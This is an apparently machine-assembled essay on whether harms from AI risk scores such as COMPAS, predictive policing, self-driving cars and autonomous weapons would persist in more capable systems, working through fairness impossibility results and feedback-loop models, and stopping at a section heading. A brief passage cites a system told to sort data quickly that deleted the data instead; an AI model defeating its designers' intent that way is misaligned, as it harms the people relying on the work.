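# Do Today's Concerns About AI in Criminal Justice, Transport and Warfare Apply to Later, More Capable Systems?

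## The question and how researchers approach it

Courts, police forces, car companies and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that can deprive people of their freedom or their lives. Some systems estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again, some drive cars, and some propose targets for attack. Researchers and journalists have documented many harms from these systems, and lawmakers have begun to write rules to prevent them. But the evidence nearly always concerns one product at one point in time, and the products change fast. Anyone who wants to act on that evidence needs to know whether the same concerns will apply to a later system, meaning a newer or more capable one that does the same job.

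The question is which of today's concerns about AI in criminal justice, transport and warfare would remain if the systems were far better at their jobs. In criminal justice, ProPublica reporters found in 2016 that COMPAS, a score US courts consult on the risk of reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. In transport, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while driving itself with a human safety driver on board. In warfare, people fear that an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated, will mistake a civilian for a fighter.

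Better recognition would remove most of the worry about the self-driving car, since a car that recognises a pedestrian in time can brake. Better prediction would less clearly resolve the worry about the risk score, because its developers can only check its predictions against records, usually of new arrests. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests better will reproduce that disparity more accurately. For the autonomous weapon, better recognition would address the fear of mistakes but not the objection that no machine should decide to kill.

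A contingent objection rests on what present systems do badly, such as "self-driving cars miss pedestrians in the dark", and could lapse if they improved. An in-principle objection opposes giving a machine a task at all, however well it performs. For example, someone who holds that only a human being may decide to take a human life will not change their mind because of a lower error rate. The complaint about the risk score does not fit neatly into either category. It could lapse, but only if somebody changed the records or the way courts use the score, because a more capable model alone would not fix either.

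Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, addressed all three fields in one argument. Debates about self-driving cars often turn to "trolley problems", in which a vehicle must choose between several disasters. Eckersley wrote that engineers find these somewhat absurd, because their actual difficulty is picking out pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles from noisy data. He thought courts and weapons were different, because weighing one harm against another is central to what systems in those fields do. A risk score at least notionally weighs danger to the public against the damage that prison does to defendants and their families. A weapon may have to weigh threats to soldiers against the lives of civilians.

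Eckersley gave a mathematical reason why better engineering does not resolve conflicts like these. He drew on impossibility theorems from population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with when one population is better than another. Each theorem applies several principles that most people find hard to give up to a series of possible worlds. One principle requires the second world to be at least as good as the first, another requires the third to be at least as good as the second, and so on, until the last principle requires the first world to be better than the final one. A ranking cannot be circular, so no complete ranking satisfies all the principles. This limit applies to any system, weak or powerful, that puts every outcome on a single scale.

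His remedy was to let the system answer "cannot compare" for some pairs of outcomes. He proved that at least two of the principles must then become uncertain, because if only one did, the others would form a chain that settles the comparison meant to stay open. The theorems he worked through concern the size and welfare of whole populations, a different problem from deciding bail, though he noted that research on fair decisions was already producing its own impossibility results. A different design would partly meet his objection, so it is not an objection to machines in principle. But he does establish that a harm can have a cause that greater capability would not remove.

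### Presentists and futurists

Most of the argument over which AI harms deserve attention has instead been about whether to focus on the near term or the long term. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to AI that might transform the world much later. Baum admitted that he was generalising and that some experts hold both views.

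The dispute goes back decades. Baum traced the futurists to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of self-improving machines that would far surpass human intelligence. When the first predictions of human-level machines failed, most of the field turned to narrow, practical systems and grew wary of grand forecasts. The two sides resumed their argument after deep learning began to work and Nick Bostrom set out the forecasts in sober philosophical terms in *Superintelligence* (2014).

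Their motives differ enough to explain why they talk past each other. Some futurists, on Baum's account, simply want to build general intelligence. Others begin with ethics: if all lives count equally then future lives count too, there could be many more of them than there are people now, and so even a small chance that AI destroys that future matters enormously. Presentists begin with the systems that exist. Many of the computer scientists among them regard long-term AI as untestable, hence outside normal science. (Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared the worry to one about overpopulation on Mars.)

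Baum took an example from criminal justice. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had written in *The New York Times* in 2016 that talk of an existential threat from AI was a distraction from real problems, including racial bias in software that assesses offenders. A strict futurist might ignore that bias because its effect on the far future is probably small. Baum pointed out the irony that the futurist would do so on the same principle of equality that makes racial bias wrong.

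He wanted the main division to be instead between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who care about its effects on society. Presentists and futurists in the second group could then work together on professional norms, technical research into unintended harm, and policy general enough to still apply when the technology changes. He also said that what is now long-term AI may one day become near-term AI, and that norms researchers adopt for today's systems might last until then.

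In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it is a mistake to separate the two. People who worry about the long term should follow present debates, they said, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect what happens later. People who work on immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias could in turn use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency planning. Like Baum, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh make a good case for cooperation, but a person who studies risk scores cannot tell from either argument which findings will still apply once the software is replaced.

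Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, get closer, because they take the two labels apart. Among the usual examples of "near-term" issues they list self-driving car accidents, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. They then show that writers who use the labels mix up four dimensions:

- capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future
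- certainty: whether to stay with effects that researchers understand fairly well or to take on speculative ones
- extremity: whether to consider effects at every scale or to give priority to the very large ones

Each of these dimensions is a matter of degree, and a concern can be near on one and far on another. For instance, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, which would be a distant impact of present capabilities. Confusing the dimensions has already led to bad arguments. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to rebut Bostrom by citing a survey to show that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument never depended on its arriving soon. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI in courts or cars by taking "near-term" to mean that a problem will soon be over, when it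 may only mean that the problem exists today.

The question about the score, the car and the weapon concerns the first dimension. It is about what happens to the harm when a more capable system does the same job. The later system might be only a year newer, so researchers can study the question without taking a view on superintelligence.

The two communities have stayed apart since then, at least in print. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They labelled authors by the vocabulary of their papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. The communities are probably less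 isolated than these figures suggest, because 51% of the authors with at least two papers used keywords from both fields.

Two recent works describe much the same debate. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compares it to a snake eating its own tail. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports a significant overlap in the problems the two communities study, which both underappreciate. It raises as an open question whether today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control could lie on one continuum of unequal power and shrinking human agency. If such a continuum exists, successive versions of one system doing the same job would be a sensible place to look for it.

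### Accountability now, preparation for later

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that futurism has a downside today. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions and their effects. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the outsized attention given to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical kind of system with general cognitive abilities. They argue that people who treat AGI as inevitable turn a guess into a fixed constraint on policy, when a society could decide whether to promote or avoid it.

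Loi and colleagues' sharper criticism is that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people gives a product that outweighs any harm to people alive now, including any violation of their rights. Yet the 1% comes from experts' personal judgments about something without precedent, not from a frequency observed over many trials. Loi and colleagues also suggest that neglecting present harms could itself end in catastrophe, because violations of human rights erode democracy, and eroded democracies fail to coordinate and then cannot deal with existential threats. They call this as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI, although that comparison is itself a subjective judgment of the kind they criticise in others.

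Roytburg and Miller call the general complaint the "distraction argument" and pair it with an opposing complaint, the "scoping argument", that calls for justice or inclusivity often lack the technical detail an engineer would need to act on them. How much harm the distraction does must also depend on how likely the distant threat is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about the leading arguments for existential risk from AI may make work on other causes, such as poverty and global health, relatively more attractive, and that these doubts also bear on the balance between immediate and distant harms from AI.

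Loi and colleagues argue persuasively against a method of ranking causes. Their argument applies less to an inquiry that starts from a harm that has already happened and traces it into the next model. Such an inquiry should still take a warning from their argument. A better score next year does not help a defendant who is in jail this year because of a faulty one, and it is convenient for vendors to say that "the technology is improving."

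Others argue that advanced AI brings problems that are both larger and different in kind. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, by three law professors (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024), argues that designers can rarely specify everything they want from a system, and that a capable system may follow its instructions while defeating their intention. They mention a system that was told to sort data quickly and deleted the data. They add that the more complex and capable a misaligned system is, the more harm it might do.

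Greater capability helps when a system falls short of its task, as when a car overlooks a pedestrian, but it makes a system that pursues a badly specified goal more dangerous. Anyone who expects capability to fix all of today's problems has generalised from the first kind of failure. The deleted data is a small anecdote and cannot by itself show how serious the second kind would be in a court or on a battlefield.

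Tokson and colleagues think that regulators can address present harms and future risks together. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can expose toxic output today and also show how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations. Liability for accidents with autonomous vehicles compensates for present harm, and developers learn from it to test carefully before release. Legislators can amend an existing law to cover new threats more easily than they can write a new one. People who are not moved by discrimination may also support regulation because they fear catastrophe.

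This argument is plausible, but it is a political forecast that the three professors do not test. It seems most convincing where the fault lies in the model. A red team can discover that a model gives different answers about two similar defendants, but it would have difficulty discovering that a police department has asked the software to predict the wrong thing. So whether one rule can address both present and future harms depends on where the harm comes from, which has to be determined separately for each system.

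### Four questions for each case

None of these works offers a procedure for deciding whether a particular harm will outlast a particular system. Prunkl and Whittlestone come nearest, but they sort research priorities. The following questions are an original synthesis from the dispute, without the authority of a published method:

1. What causes the harm?
2. Does a later system keep that cause?
3. Does exposure grow?
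4. What do tests of later systems show?

The first question has at least five possible answers, and more than one can be true of the same case. The system may make errors, as a car does when it misses a pedestrian. The data may be skewed by earlier decisions, as arrest records can be. The people who rely on the output may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, an officer may approve a proposed target after a glance because the software has usually been right. Eckersley was especially concerned about decision tools that people are "inadequately inclined to question". The institution's purpose can also be the cause, since an army that wants a longer list of targets can get one as easily from good software as from bad. Finally, delegating the decision may itself be harmful, as opponents of autonomous weapons argue.

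Progress affects these causes differently, which is why the second question has to follow the first. Errors often become rarer in later systems. A skew in the records remains until somebody collects different records or stops using the skewed ones. Automation bias could well get worse, because a person who almost never sees the machine fail has less reason to check it. A better model doesn't change the institution's purpose, and may serve it more efficiently.

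Exposure means how many decisions a system takes part in, how fast, and with how much authority. A risk score that spreads from one county's courts to a whole state gains exposure even if its code doesn't change. The expected number of wrong decisions is the number of decisions times the error rate. A system that errs in 10% of 1,000 cases makes 100 wrong decisions. If its successor errs in 1% of 100,000 cases, it makes 1,000, so it wrongs ten times as many people even though its error rate is ten times lower.

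Whether this is a loss depends on who would otherwise have decided those cases. If human officials would have got 5% of the 100,000 wrong, they would have wronged 5,000 people, and the machine is an improvement. Speed and authority complicate the comparison, because both can remove the chance for someone to object.

Exposure also affects how late a society can notice a problem and still fix it. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an undated essay from the University of Cambridge, cites racial bias in parole scores as a problem that became widely acknowledged only after highly publicised mistakes. The essay argues that as systems enter more important areas of life, mistakes do more harm and fixing them afterwards becomes less feasible. It links this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can predict a technology's effects well early on, and by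 the time the effects are clear it is often too late to change them. The essay recommends studying the next five to fifteen years, which is far enough ahead to leave time to prepare and close enough to reason about from current trends.

The fourth question provides a check on the other three, because later systems sometimes exist already and researchers can examine them rather than argue from theory that a cause must persist or must vanish. The most useful test repeats the original one on the newer system and changes nothing else. Such tests are uncommon, and a developer's own accuracy figures often take their place. Those figures are evidence about errors, but they reveal little about whether judges or soldiers check the machine's output. Finding that out requires a study of people at work.

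No test result can settle an in-principle objection. Someone who opposes letting machines decide to kill can accept every figure on a weapon's accuracy and still oppose it. Good results can remove the contingent objections that people usually raise alongside the in-principle one, and some people will then find that those were the ones they cared about.

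## Risk scores for reoffending

Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). ProPublica reported that COMPAS scores are derived from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. On the recidivism scale of 1 to 10, Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

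ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the test behind its 2016 finding of racial bias. The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used COMPAS to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. They obtained the scores of 11,757 people the county assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014, then searched public records up to April 2016 for new arrests. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, because Northpointe's guide described the score as a prediction of a new offence in that period. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

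| Broward County, two-year follow-up | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those scored medium or high who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate: share of those with no new arrest who had scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of those with a new arrest who had scored low | 28% | 48% |

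Among people whom police did not arrest again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. The disparity was larger when the reporters counted only high scores, with Black defendants three times as likely to get a false high-risk rating.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. The company argued that a high rating should mean the same likelihood of rearrest whatever the defendant's race, as Chouldechova recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). She confirmed that COMPAS roughly meets this standard, and the 63% and 59% in the table are close. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a related objection from Sam Corbett-Davies and others, that more Black defendants have high scores partly because more of them have prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending.

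ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that when the reporters could not follow people for a full two years, they dropped those with no new arrest but kept those with one. This wrongly left 998 repeat offenders in the data and inflated the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates in the table are therefore too high. The false positive rates are not affected, because they count only people with no new arrest.

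Northpointe's defence works less well for sex than for race. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men with the same rating, so a judge who treats the two ratings as equal will overestimate the danger from women. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites later research that also found COMPAS puts too many women in its high-risk groups. Broward County could have fixed this fault by buying the separate version that Northpointe sold for women, which it did not use, but the racial disparity had no such easy fix.

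### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the standards ProPublica and Northpointe applied are linked by arithmetic. Her equation needs four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group whom police arrest again.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high-risk whom police arrest again.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score had not flagged.
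- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people with no new arrest whom the score had flagged.

Take a group of N people. Police arrest pN of them again, and the score had flagged a share 1−FNR of those, so it makes pN × (1−FNR) correct flags. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, which means that each one comes with (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1−p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

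FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If two groups have different base rates and the same positive predictive value, they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A risk score therefore cannot meet both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's when police rearrest one group more often than the other.

The equation can also be used to break down the Broward disparity roughly into three factors. The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants multiplies that by 0.85, and their lower false negative rate multiplies it by 1.38. The difference in base rates therefore directly produces only part of the disparity, but it also partly explains the lower false negative rate, since a group with more high scores has fewer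 people below any given cut-off.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about three conditions for scores that express a probability, without a cut-off. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for other scores. Balance for the negative class means that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the positive class means the same for people who do. A score can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those exceptions nearly holds.

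The proof applies however the scores are produced, whether by a questionnaire, a neural network or a panel of judges who write down probabilities. A court that gave up software would therefore still face the conflict.

### What better prediction would change

Suppose that two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and that the score has the same PPV and the same FNR for both. The equation then gives these false positive rates:

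| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 40% base rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 0.6, FNR 0.35 | 43.3% | 28.9% | 14.4 points | 1.5 |
| PPV 0.9, FNR 0.1 | 10.0% | 6.7% | 3.3 points | 1.5 |

The better score wrongly flags far fewer people in both groups, and the gap between the groups' false positive rates shrinks by three quarters. The ratio of those rates stays the same, because PPV and FNR cancel when one rate is divided by the other. The ratio therefore depends only on the base-rate term, p/(1−p), which is 1 for one group and two thirds for the other.

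Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing shows why both numbers matter. She imagined a court that gives every high-risk defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average extra penalty for the group with the higher base rate equals the gap multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum. If that difference is 12 months, the extra penalty falls from about 1.7 months to 0.4 as the score improves. But if the minimum is no jail, people in that group who would not have reoffended are still 1.5 times as likely to go to jail as their counterparts in the other group. A defendant who worries about being jailed for nothing should welcome the better score, but it hardly weakens the objection that one group bears more than its share of the mistakes.

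A court could instead give up one of the equalities. Chouldechova calculated that, if PPV were kept equal, lowering the Black false positive rate in Broward to the white rate would mean COMPAS missed about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. She preferred, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ a little between groups, which can close much of the gap in both kinds of error. Courts could do this by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but the same score would then lead to different treatment depending on race.

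Newer systems can make a similar trade without separate cut-offs. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which small language models wrote 32 chains of reasoning about each defendant in a set of COMPAS cases. Some chains gave race as a reason to expect reoffending. A second model scored every step for bias, and the final answer came from a vote weighted towards the fairer chains. The gap in false positives between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75% with no loss of accuracy.

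This result is useful because it shows that some of the disparity in these models was avoidable, but the theorems still apply. With one of the models, the gap between the groups in how many actual reoffenders the system identified was larger than under a simple majority vote. Hall and colleagues also did not check calibration, so it is unclear whether "high risk" still meant the same thing for both groups.

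### How accurate can a score become?

The more accurate score in the table is hypothetical. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these tools by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the scores of each group follow a bell curve and the two curves have equal spread, the less accurate score in the table has an AUC of roughly 0.65 to 0.75 and the more accurate one has an AUC above 0.95.

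Real tools perform about as well as the weaker one. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, AUCs in studies with more than 500 people ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, asked whether COMPAS needed its long questionnaire. They showed short descriptions of Broward defendants to people recruited online who had no particular expertise. The pooled guesses were right roughly two times in three, about as often as COMPAS. A simple model that used only age and the number of prior convictions also matched COMPAS. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) fitted a similar model to the same data, using only age and prior adult crimes, and got an AUC of 0.72, near the top of the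 range for professional tools.

In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin and co-authors (2020) disputed what Dressel and Farid's experiment showed about human judgment. They repeated it and noted that the original participants were told the right answer after every case, feedback that judges do not get. Without that feedback people did worse, especially when reoffending was rare, and statistical models outperformed people when both had more information about each defendant. These findings are a good reason not to replace the score with unaided intuition, but a much weaker reason to expect that scores will become accurate in absolute terms.

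The Fragile Families Challenge, a prediction contest whose results appeared in 2020, suggests that the difficulty extends beyond crime. Its 160 teams used thousands of facts collected from birth about several thousand children to predict outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The contest is indirect evidence because none of the outcomes was an arrest, but it tested the common hope that modern methods will find patterns in rich data that older ones missed.

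Training on more criminal records has not clearly improved predictions either. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reused a statistical model trained on 70% of a Pennsylvania dataset of more than 110,000 sentencing profiles. In 67% of the selected cases, the model correctly predicted whether the person would be rearrested within three years.

Tests of language models on this task have been discouraging so far. In *AgenticSimLaw*, Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026) gave each model the life histories of 150 young adults, from a US survey dataset of 1,412, and asked whether police would arrest each one again within three years. Since 72% of the people in the dataset had no new arrest, always answering "no" would be right about 72% of the time. None of the four commercial models exceeded 71%, and one reached 71% by answering "no" every time. A small open model scored 77%, though Chun and colleagues suspected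 overfitting. A conventional statistical method scored 76%. Staging a trial with separate prosecutor, defence and judge agents made results more consistent but barely more accurate.

The commercial models tested, including o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind those of late 2026, so the test cannot show what current models would do. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found, using different data, that a language model's predictions of recidivism explained nothing beyond what the ordinary variables already explained. Those variables, including a defendant's prior history, themselves explained little in that data.

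A stronger model alone may not be enough. In Kleinberg and colleagues' proof, "perfect prediction" is a property of the records, which requires that any two people with identical records go on to do the same thing. If two 23-year-olds have the same file and only one reoffends, no system given only that file can tell them apart, however capable it is.

Different information might make risk scores more accurate. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used a language model to measure features of written exchanges between people in a low-security correctional facility. These features predicted recidivism where the usual variables were of little use. A later system could therefore become more accurate by reading what prisoners write to one another, although many people would regard that as a new harm. Some existing tools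 could also be improved. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and trained replacements that were significantly more accurate on the prison system's data.

### Arrests stand in for crimes

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but all these accuracy figures measure predictions against records, usually of new arrests. Chouldechova noted that, according to FBI figures, US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people whom a study counts as not reoffending may have reoffended without being caught. Police also sometimes arrest innocent people. Prison records have a similar weakness, since a person can return to prison for reasons other than a new crime.

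These errors raise a question of fairness when police catch one group more often than another; if they fell evenly on everyone, they would mostly add noise. For example, if 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other, the records will show reoffending rates of 18% and 12%. A model that predicted rearrest perfectly would flag a 50% larger share of the more heavily policed group, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. Measured against the records, it would have no false positives or false negatives and would pass every test in this section.

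A weak model would blur that difference because it would make many mistakes in both groups, so this part of the concern about risk scores could get worse as models improve. A validation study cannot detect this problem by comparing the scores with more arrest records. The problem can also grow if a high score leads to closer surveillance and therefore more arrests. This feedback loop matters even more in predictive policing.

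The Broward data are not enough to determine how much of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing and how much reflects behaviour. The answer also affects Corbett-Davies's point about prior arrests. If police arrest Black residents more readily, prior arrests bias the score, and later arrests then appear to confirm it. Surveys of victims, or outcomes that depend less on police discretion, would help to separate the effects of policing from differences in behaviour.

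### Contesting a score

Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its COMPAS formula, including that it considers education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Outsiders have had to reconstruct the formula from scores and records, and a wrong assumption can undermine their results. For instance, if they guess wrong about how COMPAS treats age, they can draw the wrong conclusion about how it treats race.

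Eric Loomis challenged this secrecy in Wisconsin after a judge cited his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not defend himself against a calculation he was not allowed to see. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court also held that a judge may not treat the score as the deciding factor, and that the report containing it must carry written warnings, including one that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

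The ruling let Loomis correct a wrong input but not question the weight it carried. A warning label does not enable a judge to question that weight either. Two facts about a defendant predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS does, so the justification for keeping its formula secret was also weak. A court could publish a two-variable formula on one page, and any defence lawyer could work through it.

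A later system might be harder to contest even if nobody kept it secret. The courtroom simulation by Chun and colleagues produces a full transcript for each prediction rather than only a number. But they warn that the transcripts are plausible explanations that may not be faithful, and that the models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy. A defendant could therefore refute every argument in a transcript without addressing what actually produced the prediction. A judge can order a company to disclose a formula, but cannot obtain a faithful explanation from a developer who does not have one.

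Defendants may have a better argument when equally accurate models rate them differently. The Catalan study found that such models often disagree about the same person, and someone whom one model rates high-risk and another rates low-risk can reasonably call the rating arbitrary. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites research finding that equally accurate alternatives almost always exist, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* treats them as an opportunity to choose a less discriminatory model with little loss of accuracy. To make this argument, though, a defendant needs the data and somebody who can train an alternative model.

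Software could make some of that expertise cheaper. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge charges and sentences with statistical evidence of racial disparity. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a free tool that searches 95,000 prison records for comparable cases, calculates the disparities with ordinary code and has a language model draft the report. Komarla estimates that this takes an hour, compared with weeks or months to hire a statistician and obtain the records. The courts may be the bigger obstacle. A state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a hearing, and two of those claims failed. The tool analyses sentences, not risk scores, but a defendant trying to show that a score was biased would need the same kind of help.

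### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act permits other tools that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending, but classes them as high-risk. Their providers must, among other duties, document how the system works, arrange for human oversight and show an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

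These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for risk assessment tools and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act also requires providers to examine their training data for possible bias. This may matter more than the accuracy requirement, because a provider could meet the accuracy requirement by predicting arrests very well.

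## Predictions of where crime will happen

Place-based predictive policing estimates the risk of crime at particular places and times, rather than the risk posed by one person, so that police can send patrols in advance. The best-known product was PredPol, which its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021. It gave officers a daily map marking the 500-by-500-foot boxes with the highest predicted risk during their shift.

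PredPol's only inputs were the type, place and time of recorded crimes. Its algorithm came from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the predicted crime rate in an area at time t:

rate(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier recorded crimes there, at times tᵢ. Each crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. A burglary last night therefore raises tonight's prediction more than a burglary last month does.

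The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, reported the company's argument that leaving out race data prevented the civil rights violations seen with other predictive tools. But each tᵢ is the time of a crime that the police know about. If officers spend more time in some neighbourhoods, they will record more offences there, and the formula's predictions will send them back. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from.

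### Drug arrests in Oakland

To measure how far police records misrepresent crime, researchers need an independent estimate of crime, which rarely exists for a single city. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, built one for drug use in Oakland, California. They combined a synthetic population, simulated residents whose demographics match the city's, with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of Oakland used illegal drugs.

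Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and varied mainly with population density. But two mostly non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square of the map. The algorithm would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. In another simulation, they assumed officers would discover 20% more crime in the places the algorithm flagged, and added those crimes to its data. The predicted crime rate in those places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

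No police force ever acted on these predictions. The drug-use estimate also has an obvious weakness, since it places people where they live, but they may buy or use drugs elsewhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the loop would arise even if the records were representative at the start. This is true only if patrols find extra crime, and the 20% figure was an assumption.

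### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues used a simple model of the feedback loop, an urn of coloured balls, which let them prove its long-run outcome. In the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B.

1. The urn starts with a red ball for each past crime record from A and a black ball for each one from B.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour.
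3. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The chance of finding one equals the district's true crime rate.

Suppose the true rates are equal but past records split 60 to 40, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. The next ball added is red with probability 60%, which raises the red share to 61/101, and black with probability 40%, which lowers it to 60/101. The expected red share is therefore 0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101, which is exactly 60%. The same holds on every later day, so the expected split stays at 60/40 however long the system runs.

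Any single run drifts away from that average and settles at a random share, which follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, 95% of runs end with between about 50% and 69% of patrols in A. With 6 red and 4 black, the range is about 30% to 86%. So the system preserves the old bias on average, and when there are few records it can add a large random one. More data does not help, because the officer collects it only in the district visited that day.

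If the true rates differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. Let A's rate be 10% and B's 11%, and let x be B's current share of patrols. B's expected share of new records is then

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

which is larger than x for every value between 0 and 1. At x = 50% it is 52.4%, and at x = 90% it is 90.8%. B's share keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all the patrols, when its share of the crime is only 52.4%.

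The proof doesn't show how long this takes, and with rates this close it could take practically forever. For B to go from half of the patrols to nine in ten, the number of records from A would have to grow roughly 3.5-billion-fold. But real systems discard old records, which speeds up the shift. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with estimated drug-use rates and gave every record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 days, all patrols were going to the district that should have had 56.7% of them.

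They also tested PredPol's own algorithm, which they retrained each day on the previous 180 days of records. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct rates.

### Why a better predictor does not break the loop

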